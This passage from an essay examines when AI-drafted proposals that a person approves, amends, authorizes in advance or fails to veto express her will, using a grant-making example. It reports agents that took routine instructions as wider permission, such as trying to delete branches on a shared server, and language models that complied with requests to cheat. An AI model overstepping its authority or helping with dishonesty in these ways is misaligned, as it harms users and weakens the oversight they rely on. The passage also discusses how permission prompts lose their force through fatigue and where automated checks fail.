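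In their model, the two face several projects that look alike, and each of them would suffer badly from at least one. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is higher the more their interests agree. Before the cost of her research, she can expect

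EB + (1 − E)eαB

If Ana finds out enough to judge for herself in 25% of cases and the AI does in 90%, she really chooses 25% of the grants and the AI chooses 67.5%. In the remaining 7.5%, neither knows enough to propose anything. She could have overruled the AI every time, but accepting its proposals is sensible when she is uninformed, because a grant she picked blindly might go to a clinic that is about to close.

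The boss in this model can replace the proposed project with any other, as well as veto it. So the right to amend a proposal is only as useful as the information a person has when using it. Ana can type in $50,000, but that helps only if she has reason to think $50,000 is better, and the AI that argued for $80,000 may be her only source of information.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate. They note that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it, because by then they have no time to investigate. Ana could avoid this by ringing the clinic before the draft arrives.

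They also give bosses a reason to hold back, since subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect to get their way. This matters less for Ana, because an AI will presumably search just as hard however often she overrules it. The foundation therefore has little to lose by letting her interfere.

### What people do when they can edit

Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, tested how much difference control makes in practice. They had 54 researchers, mostly PhD students, develop a research proposal in their own field with an AI system, and randomly gave each of them one of three levels of control:

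- **Low:** they supplied keywords and adjusted a starting idea, and the AI did the rest.
- **Medium:** they could also choose the literature, tell the AI how to revise each section and select from its suggested improvements.
- **Intensive:** they could also edit the text, have the AI rewrite passages they highlighted, respond to its criticisms and alter its suggested improvements.

The groups didn't clearly differ in how much effort they reported or how well they thought the system supported their creativity. But the study could reliably detect only large differences. The researchers had calculated that they would need 160 people to detect a medium one.

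After excluding three people with extreme ratings, Liu and colleagues found that 8 participants called the proposal human work, 16 called it AI work and 27 called it co-created. The level of control didn't seem to affect these answers much, though the groups were too small for a statistical test. In interviews, people seemed to apply different standards. Some claimed the proposal as their own because the idea was theirs, while others with full control credited the AI because it had done the writing.

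People with intensive control seldom used the most direct forms of it. They saved their own edits about 2.5 times an hour and altered the AI's suggested improvements 0.6 times an hour. They gave instructions more often, responding to the AI's criticisms 9.6 times an hour and asking it to rewrite highlighted passages 5.7 times. Instructions didn't always work. When one participant asked for more detail about a sentence, the AI replaced the whole paragraph and lost important information.

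People with low control changed proposals in a cruder way, by asking for new ones. They requested full drafts 11.8 times an hour, about twice as often as those with intensive control. Ana can't change a proposal or ask for a new one.

Feelings of ownership don't follow control very closely in writing either. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could edit every AI sentence they accepted, but still felt less ownership of those texts than of the email they wrote alone. They also made fewer edits with AI help, but the software counted edits from keystrokes, so part of the drop may only mean that they typed less.

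Zhang and colleagues recommend five design patterns for preserving authorship. The AI should make suggestions only when asked, keep them short, match the writer's style, act as a coach rather than a co-author, and show its text in a different colour until the writer accepts it. This is reasonable advice, but the experiment properly tested only style matching. Suggestions were short, grey and on request in both AI tasks, and the coach appeared in only one of them, so how much those features helped is unknown. Matching the writer's style raised felt ownership, though it gave writers no extra power to change anything.

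People notice how much control they have when researchers ask about it directly. In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025), participants developed ideas with several AI "colleagues" whose discussion they could redirect at any turn. They rated their control higher than with a simpler system, though some had to work to keep the discussion on track.

### Amendment rights that nobody uses

Even if people rarely edit what an AI gives them, the right to amend a proposal can affect what the AI proposes. In the example with the $20,000 fallback, the AI stops at $80,000 because Ana has a veto, though she never uses it. A right to amend could work the same way. If the AI's designers reward it for drafts that trustees approve unchanged, it will do best by proposing $50,000 in the first place, and Ana will have nothing to edit.

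How well this works depends on how easily Ana can use her right to change the proposal. If changing the sum means rewriting the budget and the covering letter, she might prefer to accept a grant that is $10,000 too large. The AI could then propose $60,000 and still expect her to leave it unchanged.

Whether it matters that a trustee can change a proposal also depends on whether the AI's proposals respond to what she would do. A system that drafts the same grant for every trustee takes no account of her rights, and one that adapts to her has nothing to adapt to if she approves drafts unread. In all these cases, the foundation's records would show a draft that nobody changed. To tell the cases apart, the board could warn the trustees that some drafts will contain a sum it knows they would think wrong, and then see who corrects it.

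An amendment right also changes what Ana's approval means. When she can only accept or reject, approving $80,000 shows that she thinks it no worse than $20,000. If she could easily have changed the figure, and knew enough to do so, approving it shows that she is content with $80,000. Her approval then reflects more of her values, and she has more to answer for. If the board asks today why the clinic didn't get $50,000, she can fairly reply that the software gave her no way to choose it, but with an amendment right she would need a better reason.

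## Can a whole class of AI actions be approved in advance?

Correcting drafts one at a time takes Ana hours, even if she can change anything in them. To save time, she could give the AI a rule in advance, such as "Renew any grant of up to $20,000 to a clinic that treats people without insurance, provided its accounts are in order." The AI would then renew those grants without asking her. Such a rule is a standing authorization, which approves a class of actions in advance. Ana may have thought harder about the rule than she ever did about a single draft, so her approval may not be rubber-stamping, even though she never sees most of the grants that follow.

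### Governing oneself by policy

Michael Bratman's work on planning suggests how decisions on grants she never saw could still be her own. He points out that people make plans to guide what they do later, rather than deciding everything afresh, and adopt policies, which are intentions about recurring situations. Some policies concern what to count as a reason. A trustee might decide to give no weight to a moving covering letter. Frankfurt had left it unclear why a desire about another desire should count as the person's own view. Bratman answers that a person's policies connect what she does over time, so that her choices in May fit what she decided in January and what she expects to do in June.

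By this standard, a hundred separate approvals may not express Ana's will well. Each could depend on how tired she was or which draft she opened first. A rule she worked out over a week could express much more of what she values.

But Bratman's planner applies her own policies, and she can make an exception without giving the policy up. Someone who never lends money to relatives may still lend some to a sister whose house has burned down. When an AI applies Ana's policy, she isn't there to notice that a case is odd.

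The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The people who made the rule were thinking of cars, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart argued that rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Suppose one of Ana's clinics starts treating uninsured patients free of charge if they join a drug company's trials. The clinic still fits her rule, so the AI renews the grant. Ana had no wishes about this case, so the AI hasn't misread them. She took the risk of such cases when she wrote the rule, so the board can fairly ask her about the grant, but the renewal doesn't express her judgement.

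### Acting in someone else's name

Lawyers have long treated an authorised act as the act of the person who authorised it. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, traces the idea through early English cases. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt held that a man could authorise someone else to endorse a bill of exchange in his name, and that "it is the same as if he had done it himself".

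In modern American law, an agent has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. The law usually doesn't attribute other acts to the principal unless the principal ratifies them afterwards, but apparent authority is an important exception. It protects people who reasonably relied on appearances, so it can bind a principal to something she had forbidden. If Ana tells a clinic that her human assistant handles renewals, but privately limits him to $20,000, the clinic may be able to hold the foundation to a renewal of $25,000.

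British government relies on a broader principle, from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the war, an official requisitioned a food company's factory under powers that the law gave to a minister. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Greene said that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, and that an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own. The minister must answer to Parliament for the decision, and for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

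The Carltona principle has limits. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to hold Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider such an order personally, because of how the legislation was worded and how serious detention without trial is. The order was invalid, so the court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape.

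The principle may not cover software, since Lord Greene was talking about responsible officials. For social security, Parliament settled the question in the Social Security Act 1998, which expressly lets a computer make the minister's decisions if an official is responsible for operating it.

Carltona works well as an account of who is answerable for a decision, but it would be a poor account of whose values the decision expresses, because a minister can be appalled by what an official has done in his name. If Ana's foundation adopted the same principle for its AI, she would have to defend the grant to the clinic with the drug trials even if she would never have made it herself.

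### Categories and names in the autopen dispute

The dispute over President Joe Biden's use of an autopen, a device that reproduces a signature, concerns this kind of approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Biden granted clemency to 4,245 people, more than any other US president, and made over 95% of those grants in his last three and a half months. He shortened 2,490 sentences on 17 January 2025.

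In 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a president may have a subordinate affix his signature to a bill he has decided to sign, but it stressed that it was not suggesting he could delegate the decision. The harder question in the dispute is therefore what Biden had decided, rather than whether a machine could sign for him.

Biden says he made all the clemency decisions. *Trump doubles down on autopen claims* (Oppenheim, 2025) reports that Biden and his aides told the *New York Times* that, for large batches, he had approved categories and standards rather than reviewing each person. There is precedent for this. In 1977 Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders as a group, without listing them by name, and few would deny that the decision was his.

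Republican critics say aides made decisions that belonged to President Biden. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), which draws on 14 interviews and depositions, calls executive actions that staff performed and signed by autopen "null and void". The Washington Examiner's *Biden staffers exercised presidential powers without authorization, House GOP Oversight report finds* adds that the committee found that 32 of 51 clemency warrants had digital copies of Biden's signature and no record from the time linking him to the decision. The missing records don't show that he made no decision, but without them others have little evidence besides his word that he did.

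Some of Biden's staff wanted better records. Axios obtained emails in which Stef Feldman, who managed the White House's paperwork, asked for confirmation that Biden had approved "the specific documents" before she would use the autopen. The late pardons of five members of his family named individuals, so nobody needed to interpret a category. But an aide wrote the email approving the use of the autopen and sent it from the chief of staff's account. A person close to the chief of staff told Axios that he had authorised her to do so.

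The best argument against approving by category applies regardless of the machine or Biden's health. It came from Bradley Weinsheimer, a senior Justice Department lawyer, who called the White House's description of the 2,490 people as convicted of nonviolent drug offences "untrue, or at least misleading". One of them had killed a woman and her two-year-old daughter and pleaded guilty to charges related to murder. The department had marked his case as problematic, but Weinsheimer didn't know whether Biden was aware of such backgrounds. If Biden meant to help only people with no history of violence, this man was outside the category he approved; if he meant anyone serving a sentence for a drug offence, the man may have been inside it, but Biden might never have considered a case like his.

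The wording of one warrant made this worse. According to The Washington Times (2025), Weinsheimer warned that it described the offences so vaguely that the commutations might have no effect, or might cover violent crimes that nobody had intended to include. In *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, Schemmel (2026) reports on internal emails in which officials struggled to interpret and correct the grants.

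In December 2025 President Trump declared that every pardon signed by autopen was terminated. PolitiFact rated this false, citing legal experts who said that the Constitution doesn't require presidents to sign pardons by hand and has no mechanism for overturning them. Reports conflict on whether the criminal investigation into autopen use is still open. In March 2026, CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cited a source who said that federal prosecutors in Washington had ended it. But *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe* (Wehner and Spunt, 2026) cited a senior Justice Department official who said that it was still active, though Biden himself was unlikely to face charges.

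A president who sets a standard seems to own both the standard and each grant that clearly meets it. His claim to own the borderline grants is weaker, because someone else decided that those people met the standard. Ownership therefore seems to come in degrees, though both sides tend to treat it as all or nothing.

### Single commands and whole plans

If Ana can't review everything, she has to choose how much to approve at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before running each command and can also present a plan for a whole task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

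Anthropic also had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work on code. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the product, and it published these figures to explain why an automated check would now replace most of the prompts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so a disastrous command would not have damaged anything of theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The decline over a session may also have occurred partly because testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached the fiftieth may have been less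 careful from the start.

People could approve prompts more often than plans without ignoring the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them might be about right. A plan contains many choices, which gives a developer more to disagree with. She may also reject a plan to amend it, explaining what she wants and getting a better version. And a plan in ordinary language is easier to judge than a line of code. This last explanation is encouraging for standing authorizations, because it suggests that people can exercise more judgement over something larger than a single action if they can see what it is for.

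The standing permissions that developers give are often much cruder. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules allowed nearly any command. Someone who writes such a rule to stop the interruptions has a policy about interruptions, but she may have no view about when the agent should delete her files.

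Even a narrow instruction can be unclear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that agents had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone intended.

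### Setting a goal and looking away

Ana could also give the AI a goal, such as "treat as many patients as possible", and let it choose the method. This would cover cases she hasn't imagined, but it would let her avoid knowing how the AI gets its results. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when they can delegate like this. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report them.

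| How participants had the rolls reported | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The figures were similar in one study with 597 people and another with 801, in which about half of those offered a machine chose to use it. People were much more willing to get a dishonest result when they didn't have to spell out the lie. But the size of the drop depends partly on the dial, which had seven settings. Only the setting at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who chose the middle as a compromise counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers looked at the numbers reported instead.

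When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked machines for more of it than they asked other people. But about half of the human agents who were asked to cheat refused, even though complying would have earned them money. The language models, all from 2025 or earlier, overwhelmingly complied.

This complicates the idea that people own less of a decision when they specify less of it. A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" didn't write the lie, but it did what he wanted, and he may have chosen that setting to avoid writing the lie himself. If Ana tells the AI to maximise the number of patients and prefers not to hear how, she can't disown the clinics that rush people through in four minutes. If an honest trustee set the same goal without thinking of rushed appointments, those clinics would be less her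 own doing, although she should have asked how the AI would meet it.

### Does the AI know what she wants?

A standing authorization also depends on how well Ana can convey her values to the AI. She could describe them, or let it learn from her past decisions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested both methods on 267 people. Each made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices. An AI given only the earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an AI given only the instructions. An AI given just two well-chosen past decisions did as well as one given the instructions.

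The difference is small, and an AI given no information about the person already matched 65%. People also had trouble judging which method worked better for them. Leaving out ties, 56% chose the more accurate AI to act for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

Ana should still write her policy down, because her record can't show a resolution she made this morning to stop favouring clinics she already knows. A policy in Bratman's sense is a commitment, and people sometimes commit to something because they dislike what they have been doing. When written instructions conflicted with the record in Ellis and Huang's tests, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, so the same authorization could lead to different grants depending on which model the foundation used.

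Working closely with the AI might help avoid misunderstandings. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped design agents to represent them on household energy. They corrected the agent's description of them, compared its answers with their own and refined it where the two differed. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

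Fell then gave new scenarios to the people and their agents separately, and the agreement between them was mixed. People sometimes had no preference, but the agents always took a side, and they resembled one another more than the people did. One scenario, which the interviews had not covered, was about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person against. Some people worried about needing the car in an emergency.

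Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". People had seen the agent do well on the cases they had helped to correct, and had no way to see where it would fail. The study is small, and people often answer unfamiliar questions differently from one day to the next, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even if the agents had made no mistakes. Some participants also changed their minds to match the agent during the interviews. They may have been learning, but these changes make their satisfaction weaker evidence that the agent had understood them.

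### Four conditions for a standing authorization

Ana's rule should cover a class of grants she can picture. "Clinics that treat people without insurance, up to $20,000" does this better than "worthwhile health projects", which leaves most of the judgement to the AI. Before she adopts the rule, she could decide ten awkward applications herself, including some unlike anything the foundation has funded, and see whether the AI would decide them the same way. This would have exposed the problem with the car-charging scenario. It would also make her settle questions she hadn't noticed were open.

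Ana must be able to withdraw the authorization, and the withdrawal must reach the AI before more money goes out. People who bind themselves on purpose are an exception. A gambler who asks his bank to refuse payments to casinos for a month, whatever he says later, may be expressing his will better because he can't easily reverse the request. But he has a reason to distrust his later self, and Ana does not. If she changes her mind about clinics, it may be because she has learned something.

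Review lets her find out what decisions her rule has led to. Each quarter she could read ten files without knowing what the AI decided, make her own decision on each, and compare. If she and the AI disagree on three, she should rewrite the rule. Reading a list of grants the AI has already made would be quicker, but she would probably just agree with them, as the coin-flip trial suggests. The authorization should also expire after a year unless she renews it, since a trustee's values can change and someone else may become trustee.

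The AI also needs Ana's fresh consent for a case she never considered, but it is hard for her to rely on the AI alone to ask, because it would have to notice that the case is new. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. Ana can reduce this risk with triggers that require no judgement. The AI would have to ask her about any clinic that the foundation hasn't funded before, or that has changed its owner, fees or conditions for treating patients since she last read its file. The clinic with the drug trials would then come back to her, because its patients now have to join a trial to get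 free care.

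## Is failing to veto a way of acting?

When the AI asks Ana about an unfamiliar clinic, she may not answer. She could be ill or busy, or happy for the money to go out and see no need to say so. Whoever sets up the software must decide what it does when she doesn't answer. Suppose the $80,000 draft arrives at noon, while Ana is at the dentist with her phone off until two.

| Default | What has happened by two o'clock | What the records might show |
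|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | Nothing, and the draft is still in her queue | Pending |
| Pay unless vetoed within an hour | The clinic has $80,000 | Approved by Ana |
| Drop the draft if she doesn't answer within an hour | The draft has gone, and the clinic gets last year's $20,000 | Not supported by Ana |

Ana was in a dentist's chair in all three cases. But if the AI pays unless she vetoes, her silence is recorded as an act of approval. If the AI drops the draft, her silence counts as a failure to support the clinic. If the AI waits, her silence counts as neither. A programmer may have picked the default without asking her.

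The records could be wrong. Philosophers have long argued, mostly using cases of harm, about when the result of a person's inaction is still her doing.

### Doing and allowing

Many people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but there are several accounts of the difference. On Philippa Foot's account, people do harm if they start or sustain the sequence of events that leads to it, and allow harm if they remove an obstacle to that sequence or fail to stop it. This differs from the distinction between moving and keeping still. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Foot's example of an actor who doesn't turn up and so spoils the performance, rather than allowing it to be spoiled.

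Quinn (1989) argued in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that people usually do harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, such as pushing someone's head under water. They allow it if that contribution is an inaction, such as not throwing a life preserver.

For Jonathan Bennett, whether a person does something or allows it depends on what would have happened if she had behaved differently. If she pours salt on a slug, its death is her doing, because most other things she could have done would have left it alive. If she doesn't move it out of the path of a car, she allows its death, because it would still have died if she had done almost anything else.

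Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, returns to Foot's idea of a sequence. Bob is driving to hospital with a snakebite. If he clears the road by pushing a boulder down a slope, and it crushes a man called Victor, Bob does harm. If the boulder is already rolling towards Victor and Bob doesn't block it with his car, he allows harm. In the second case, Bob is connected to Victor's death only because his car wasn't in the way. An absence like this is normally just a background condition, but Woollard thinks it can be part of the sequence if it goes against something people take for granted.

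Suppose the $80,000 uses up money that a hospice was relying on. If the AI pays unless Ana vetoes, Bennett's account implies that she allowed this, since nearly anything she could have done in that hour would have ended in the payment. If the AI waits for approval, the same payment is her doing, because it goes out only if she presses one particular button. So a programmer could turn something Ana does into something she allows by changing a setting.

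Bennett didn't think the difference between causing harm and allowing it mattered morally in itself. In his view, allowing harm seems less bad because preventing harm is usually harder than not causing it. A trustee looking at the screen doesn't have that excuse, since vetoing takes one click, just as approving does.

Bennett's test also gives odd results. Quinn imagined a case in which, if Henry keeps completely still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so the test counts Henry's stillness as doing something, though most people would probably say that Henry let Bill die.

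On Woollard's account, the foundation's expectations matter. If everyone takes for granted that a trustee reads each draft, Ana's failure to read this one is like the actor's absence and may be part of what caused the payment. If nobody expects trustees to read drafts, her not reading it is more like Bob's car being somewhere else.

### The train that runs by itself

Quinn made an exception for machines that people let run. In his example, a passenger is riding an automatically controlled train to save five people from imminent death and sees a man trapped on the track ahead. The passenger could brake, but the five would die in the time it took to free the man, so the passenger lets the train go on. Quinn counts this as doing harm, because the passenger controls the train and wants it to continue for the sake of the five. In a passage Woollard quotes, he argues that by deliberately not stopping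 it, "you do have it continue".

If the passenger had some other reason for not braking and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping the train, Quinn would say the passenger only allowed the death.

The same test works for a veto window. If Ana has read the draft, wants the clinic to have the money and would be annoyed if a colleague vetoed it, she is using the AI to make the grant, and she acts by letting the hour run out. If she has read it but has no opinion and wouldn't mind a veto, she only allows the grant. When she is at the dentist, she doesn't know there is anything to stop, so she neither makes nor allows the grant in any sense that reflects her will.

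Woollard doubts that control and intention are the right test. Someone might see a log rolling towards her enemy and decide not to stop it because she wants him hurt. That may be wrong, but she seems to allow the harm rather than do it. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when her car skids towards a pedestrian does harm without intending any. Woollard suggests people treat the car as an extension of the driver's body.

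An AI that pays out the foundation's money in Ana's name seems more like the car than the log. But people have had a century to get used to cars, and nobody relates to an AI in quite the same way. Woollard argues that society may need new conventions about who counts as doing what a driverless car does. The foundation could adopt a convention for grants and treat every payment that a trustee doesn't veto as something she did. Ana would then be answerable for the payment that went out while she was at the dentist, but no convention could make that payment express her values.

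### Who put the barrier there?

If a foundation switches from waiting for approval to paying unless vetoed, it removes a barrier to payment. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan considered who is responsible when someone removes a barrier to harm. In one example, a person jumps from a burning building toward a net that a firefighter has placed below. An enemy who takes the net away kills the jumper, whereas the firefighter merely lets him die by moving it to catch two other people.

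On McMahan's account, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs her continued help or isn't yet working. Suppose Ana volunteers to check every payment by hand, then stops one week. She provided this protection and it depended on her effort, so if a bad payment goes through, she has only allowed it. But if the founders had installed a permanent block on unsigned payments, and a software company replaced it with a one-hour window without telling anyone, a bad payment would be partly the company's doing.

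Critics might say that people judge the enemy more harshly just because he is malicious. Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, answers with the case of a man who moves a net to save his wife. Moving the net seems permissible if it is his own, but not if it belongs to the person already falling towards it. His motive is the same in both cases, so the difference seems to depend on who owns the net.

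Another of McMahan's cases closely resembles a veto. A man has given his accountant full power to act for him, and learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to give away 10% of his income to save people in a poor village. He phones to stop the donation. Phoning is an action, but he seems only to let the villagers die. So a veto can be a way of allowing something, and if Quinn is right, failing to veto can be a way of doing something.

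It also matters whether Ana started the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who puts poison in a teapot in the morning and can still warn her victim in the afternoon. If she keeps quiet, she lets her earlier act become a killing. Intuitively, she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, though a bystander with the same choice should save the five. If Ana turned on the veto window herself on Monday, she has a stronger duty to watch what happens under it on Tuesday than a trustee who inherited it.

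### Does silence give consent?

Ana's silence might make the grant hers in another way, by counting as consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so they have all consented, provided that they were awake and heard him. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent, and a one-hour veto window meets only some of them:

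| Simmons's condition | The one-hour window |
|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for consent | Fails if Ana hasn't seen the notice |
| She has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do it | The period is definite, but an hour is too short to check a clinic's accounts |
| It is clear when the period ends | A visible countdown meets this |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | One button meets this, but a ten-page form wouldn't |
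| Objecting wouldn't have extremely bad consequences for her | Usually met, unless she would lose her post, for example |

The last condition covers only harm to the person who objects. If rejecting the draft left the clinic with nothing, Ana would not be harmed herself, so her silence could still count as consent. But a bad fallback can lead her to accept a grant far larger than she wants, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Her consent can therefore meet all five conditions and still be little evidence of what she prefers.

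The foundation could fix the other problems by giving her a week, starting when she opens the draft. But if the software has to confirm that she has opened it, it might as well ask for one more click, which would also remove the doubt about what her silence meant.

That doubt matters because Simmons holds that people can't consent unintentionally. He was arguing against John Locke, who thought that people consent to a government just by living in its territory or travelling on its roads. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defends a version of tacit consent defined as the absence of active dissent. Whatever its merits for governments, this definition would mean that a trustee who slept through a veto window had consented.

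Joseph Raz's view lies in between. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, he held that an omission can be consent if the person believes that it will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because she has this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. She needn't aim at that change. Suppose Ana sees the countdown, knows that everyone will take her silence as a yes, and goes back to her lunch because she is hungry. She has consented under Raz's definition, but Simmons could say that she never meant to consent. Raz's view seems better for deciding whether the clinic can keep the money, and Simmons's for deciding whether the grant expresses Ana's will.

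### Omission bias

People often judge harm less severely when it results from an omission rather than an action, which psychologists call omission bias. In a 1991 experiment, Spranca, Minsk and Baron described John, an amateur who is about to play the tennis star Ivan Lendl in a club final. Before the two have dinner the night before the match, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the club's house salad dressing. In one version, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. In both, John hopes that Lendl will get a stomach ache and lose the match.

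The original participants read all the versions, so they may have judged John by comparing them. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, showed each of 313 Americans only one version of this story and one version of a second story, about a car accident. Participants still rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and the person who acted as more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53, which are moderate differences. FORRT's record of replications, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists this study as the only replication so far.

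The bias looks like a mistake in John's case. He wants the same result in both versions, and warning Lendl would have been as easy as recommending the dressing. Even defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing needn't treat the two versions differently. Quinn thought doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it, but he also thought the two can be equally bad when unjustified, and John has no justification in either version.

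Jamison and colleagues' other results suggest why people make the mistake. Participants thought that the actions were more intentional than the omissions and did more to cause the harm. This is often a sensible guess in everyday life, since people who say nothing may not have noticed a problem, but participants already knew from the story what John was thinking. Participants also expected people to regret omissions slightly more than actions, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

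A board could easily make the same mistake about Ana. If it doesn't know why she was silent, it has good reason to treat her silence as weaker evidence of her views than a click would be. But if she admits that she read the draft, wanted the grant and let the deadline pass, the board shouldn't treat the grant as less her own. Jamison and colleagues asked people to judge characters in stories, so it's still unknown whether trustees feel less responsible for grants they let through than for grants they approve.

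### A veto that doesn't work

Ownership by omission depends on whether the person could have prevented the outcome, while ownership by approval may not. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses a man who sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to help. Unknown to him, the child was about to drown and he could not have saved it. He may be responsible for deciding not to try, but he doesn't seem responsible for failing to save the child.

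If the veto button was broken, Ana can own her decision not to press it, but not a failure to stop the grant. If she instead read the draft and approved it for her own reasons, Frankfurt's examples suggest that a broken "reject" button needn't make the grant any less hers.

Failing to veto a proposal can therefore make the decision one's own as fully as approving it would, though on different grounds. If Ana knew about the grant, could have stopped it, and let it through because she wanted the clinic to have the money, the decision is as much hers as if she had clicked "approve". But her silence would look the same if none of this were true, whereas a click, even a thoughtless one, would at least show that she was there.

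For a grant as large as $80,000, the foundation should make the AI wait for an answer. For small renewals under a rule Ana wrote, it could reasonably let the AI pay unless she objects. Those decisions would be hers mainly because of the thought she put into the rule, and her silence would add very little.

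## Who is blamed when an approved proposal goes wrong?

Suppose Ana approves the $80,000, and three months later the clinic goes bankrupt. The foundation's records show her name and the time of her click, so the board will probably blame her first, perhaps rightly. But the records would look the same even if the AI had left out the clinic's debts, or if the software had given her only ten seconds to decide.

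### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the role of people who take the blame when an automated system they barely control fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the person nearest to it.

Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

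Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but they had acted on wrong information, and the plant's managers had known about the pipe for weeks. Even the presidential commission, which found problems throughout the organisation, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The nose was soon so high that the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up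 and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

The pilots were partly to blame, since by Elish's own account they had enough knowledge and time to recover. But the French investigators listed several causes, including poor training and the design of the warnings, and it was mainly American news reports that reduced these to pilot error. So the pilots seem to have received more blame than they deserved.

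The nearest human does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known, and the technicians largely escaped blame.

None of these people was approving a proposal, but an idea Tesla put forward in 2015 is closer to Ana's case. When a self-driving car proposed a lane change, the driver would approve it by clicking the turn signal. Requiring the click would give the driver a real veto, but it would also give Tesla a record that the driver had agreed to a manoeuvre the car had chosen.

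### The safety driver in Tempe

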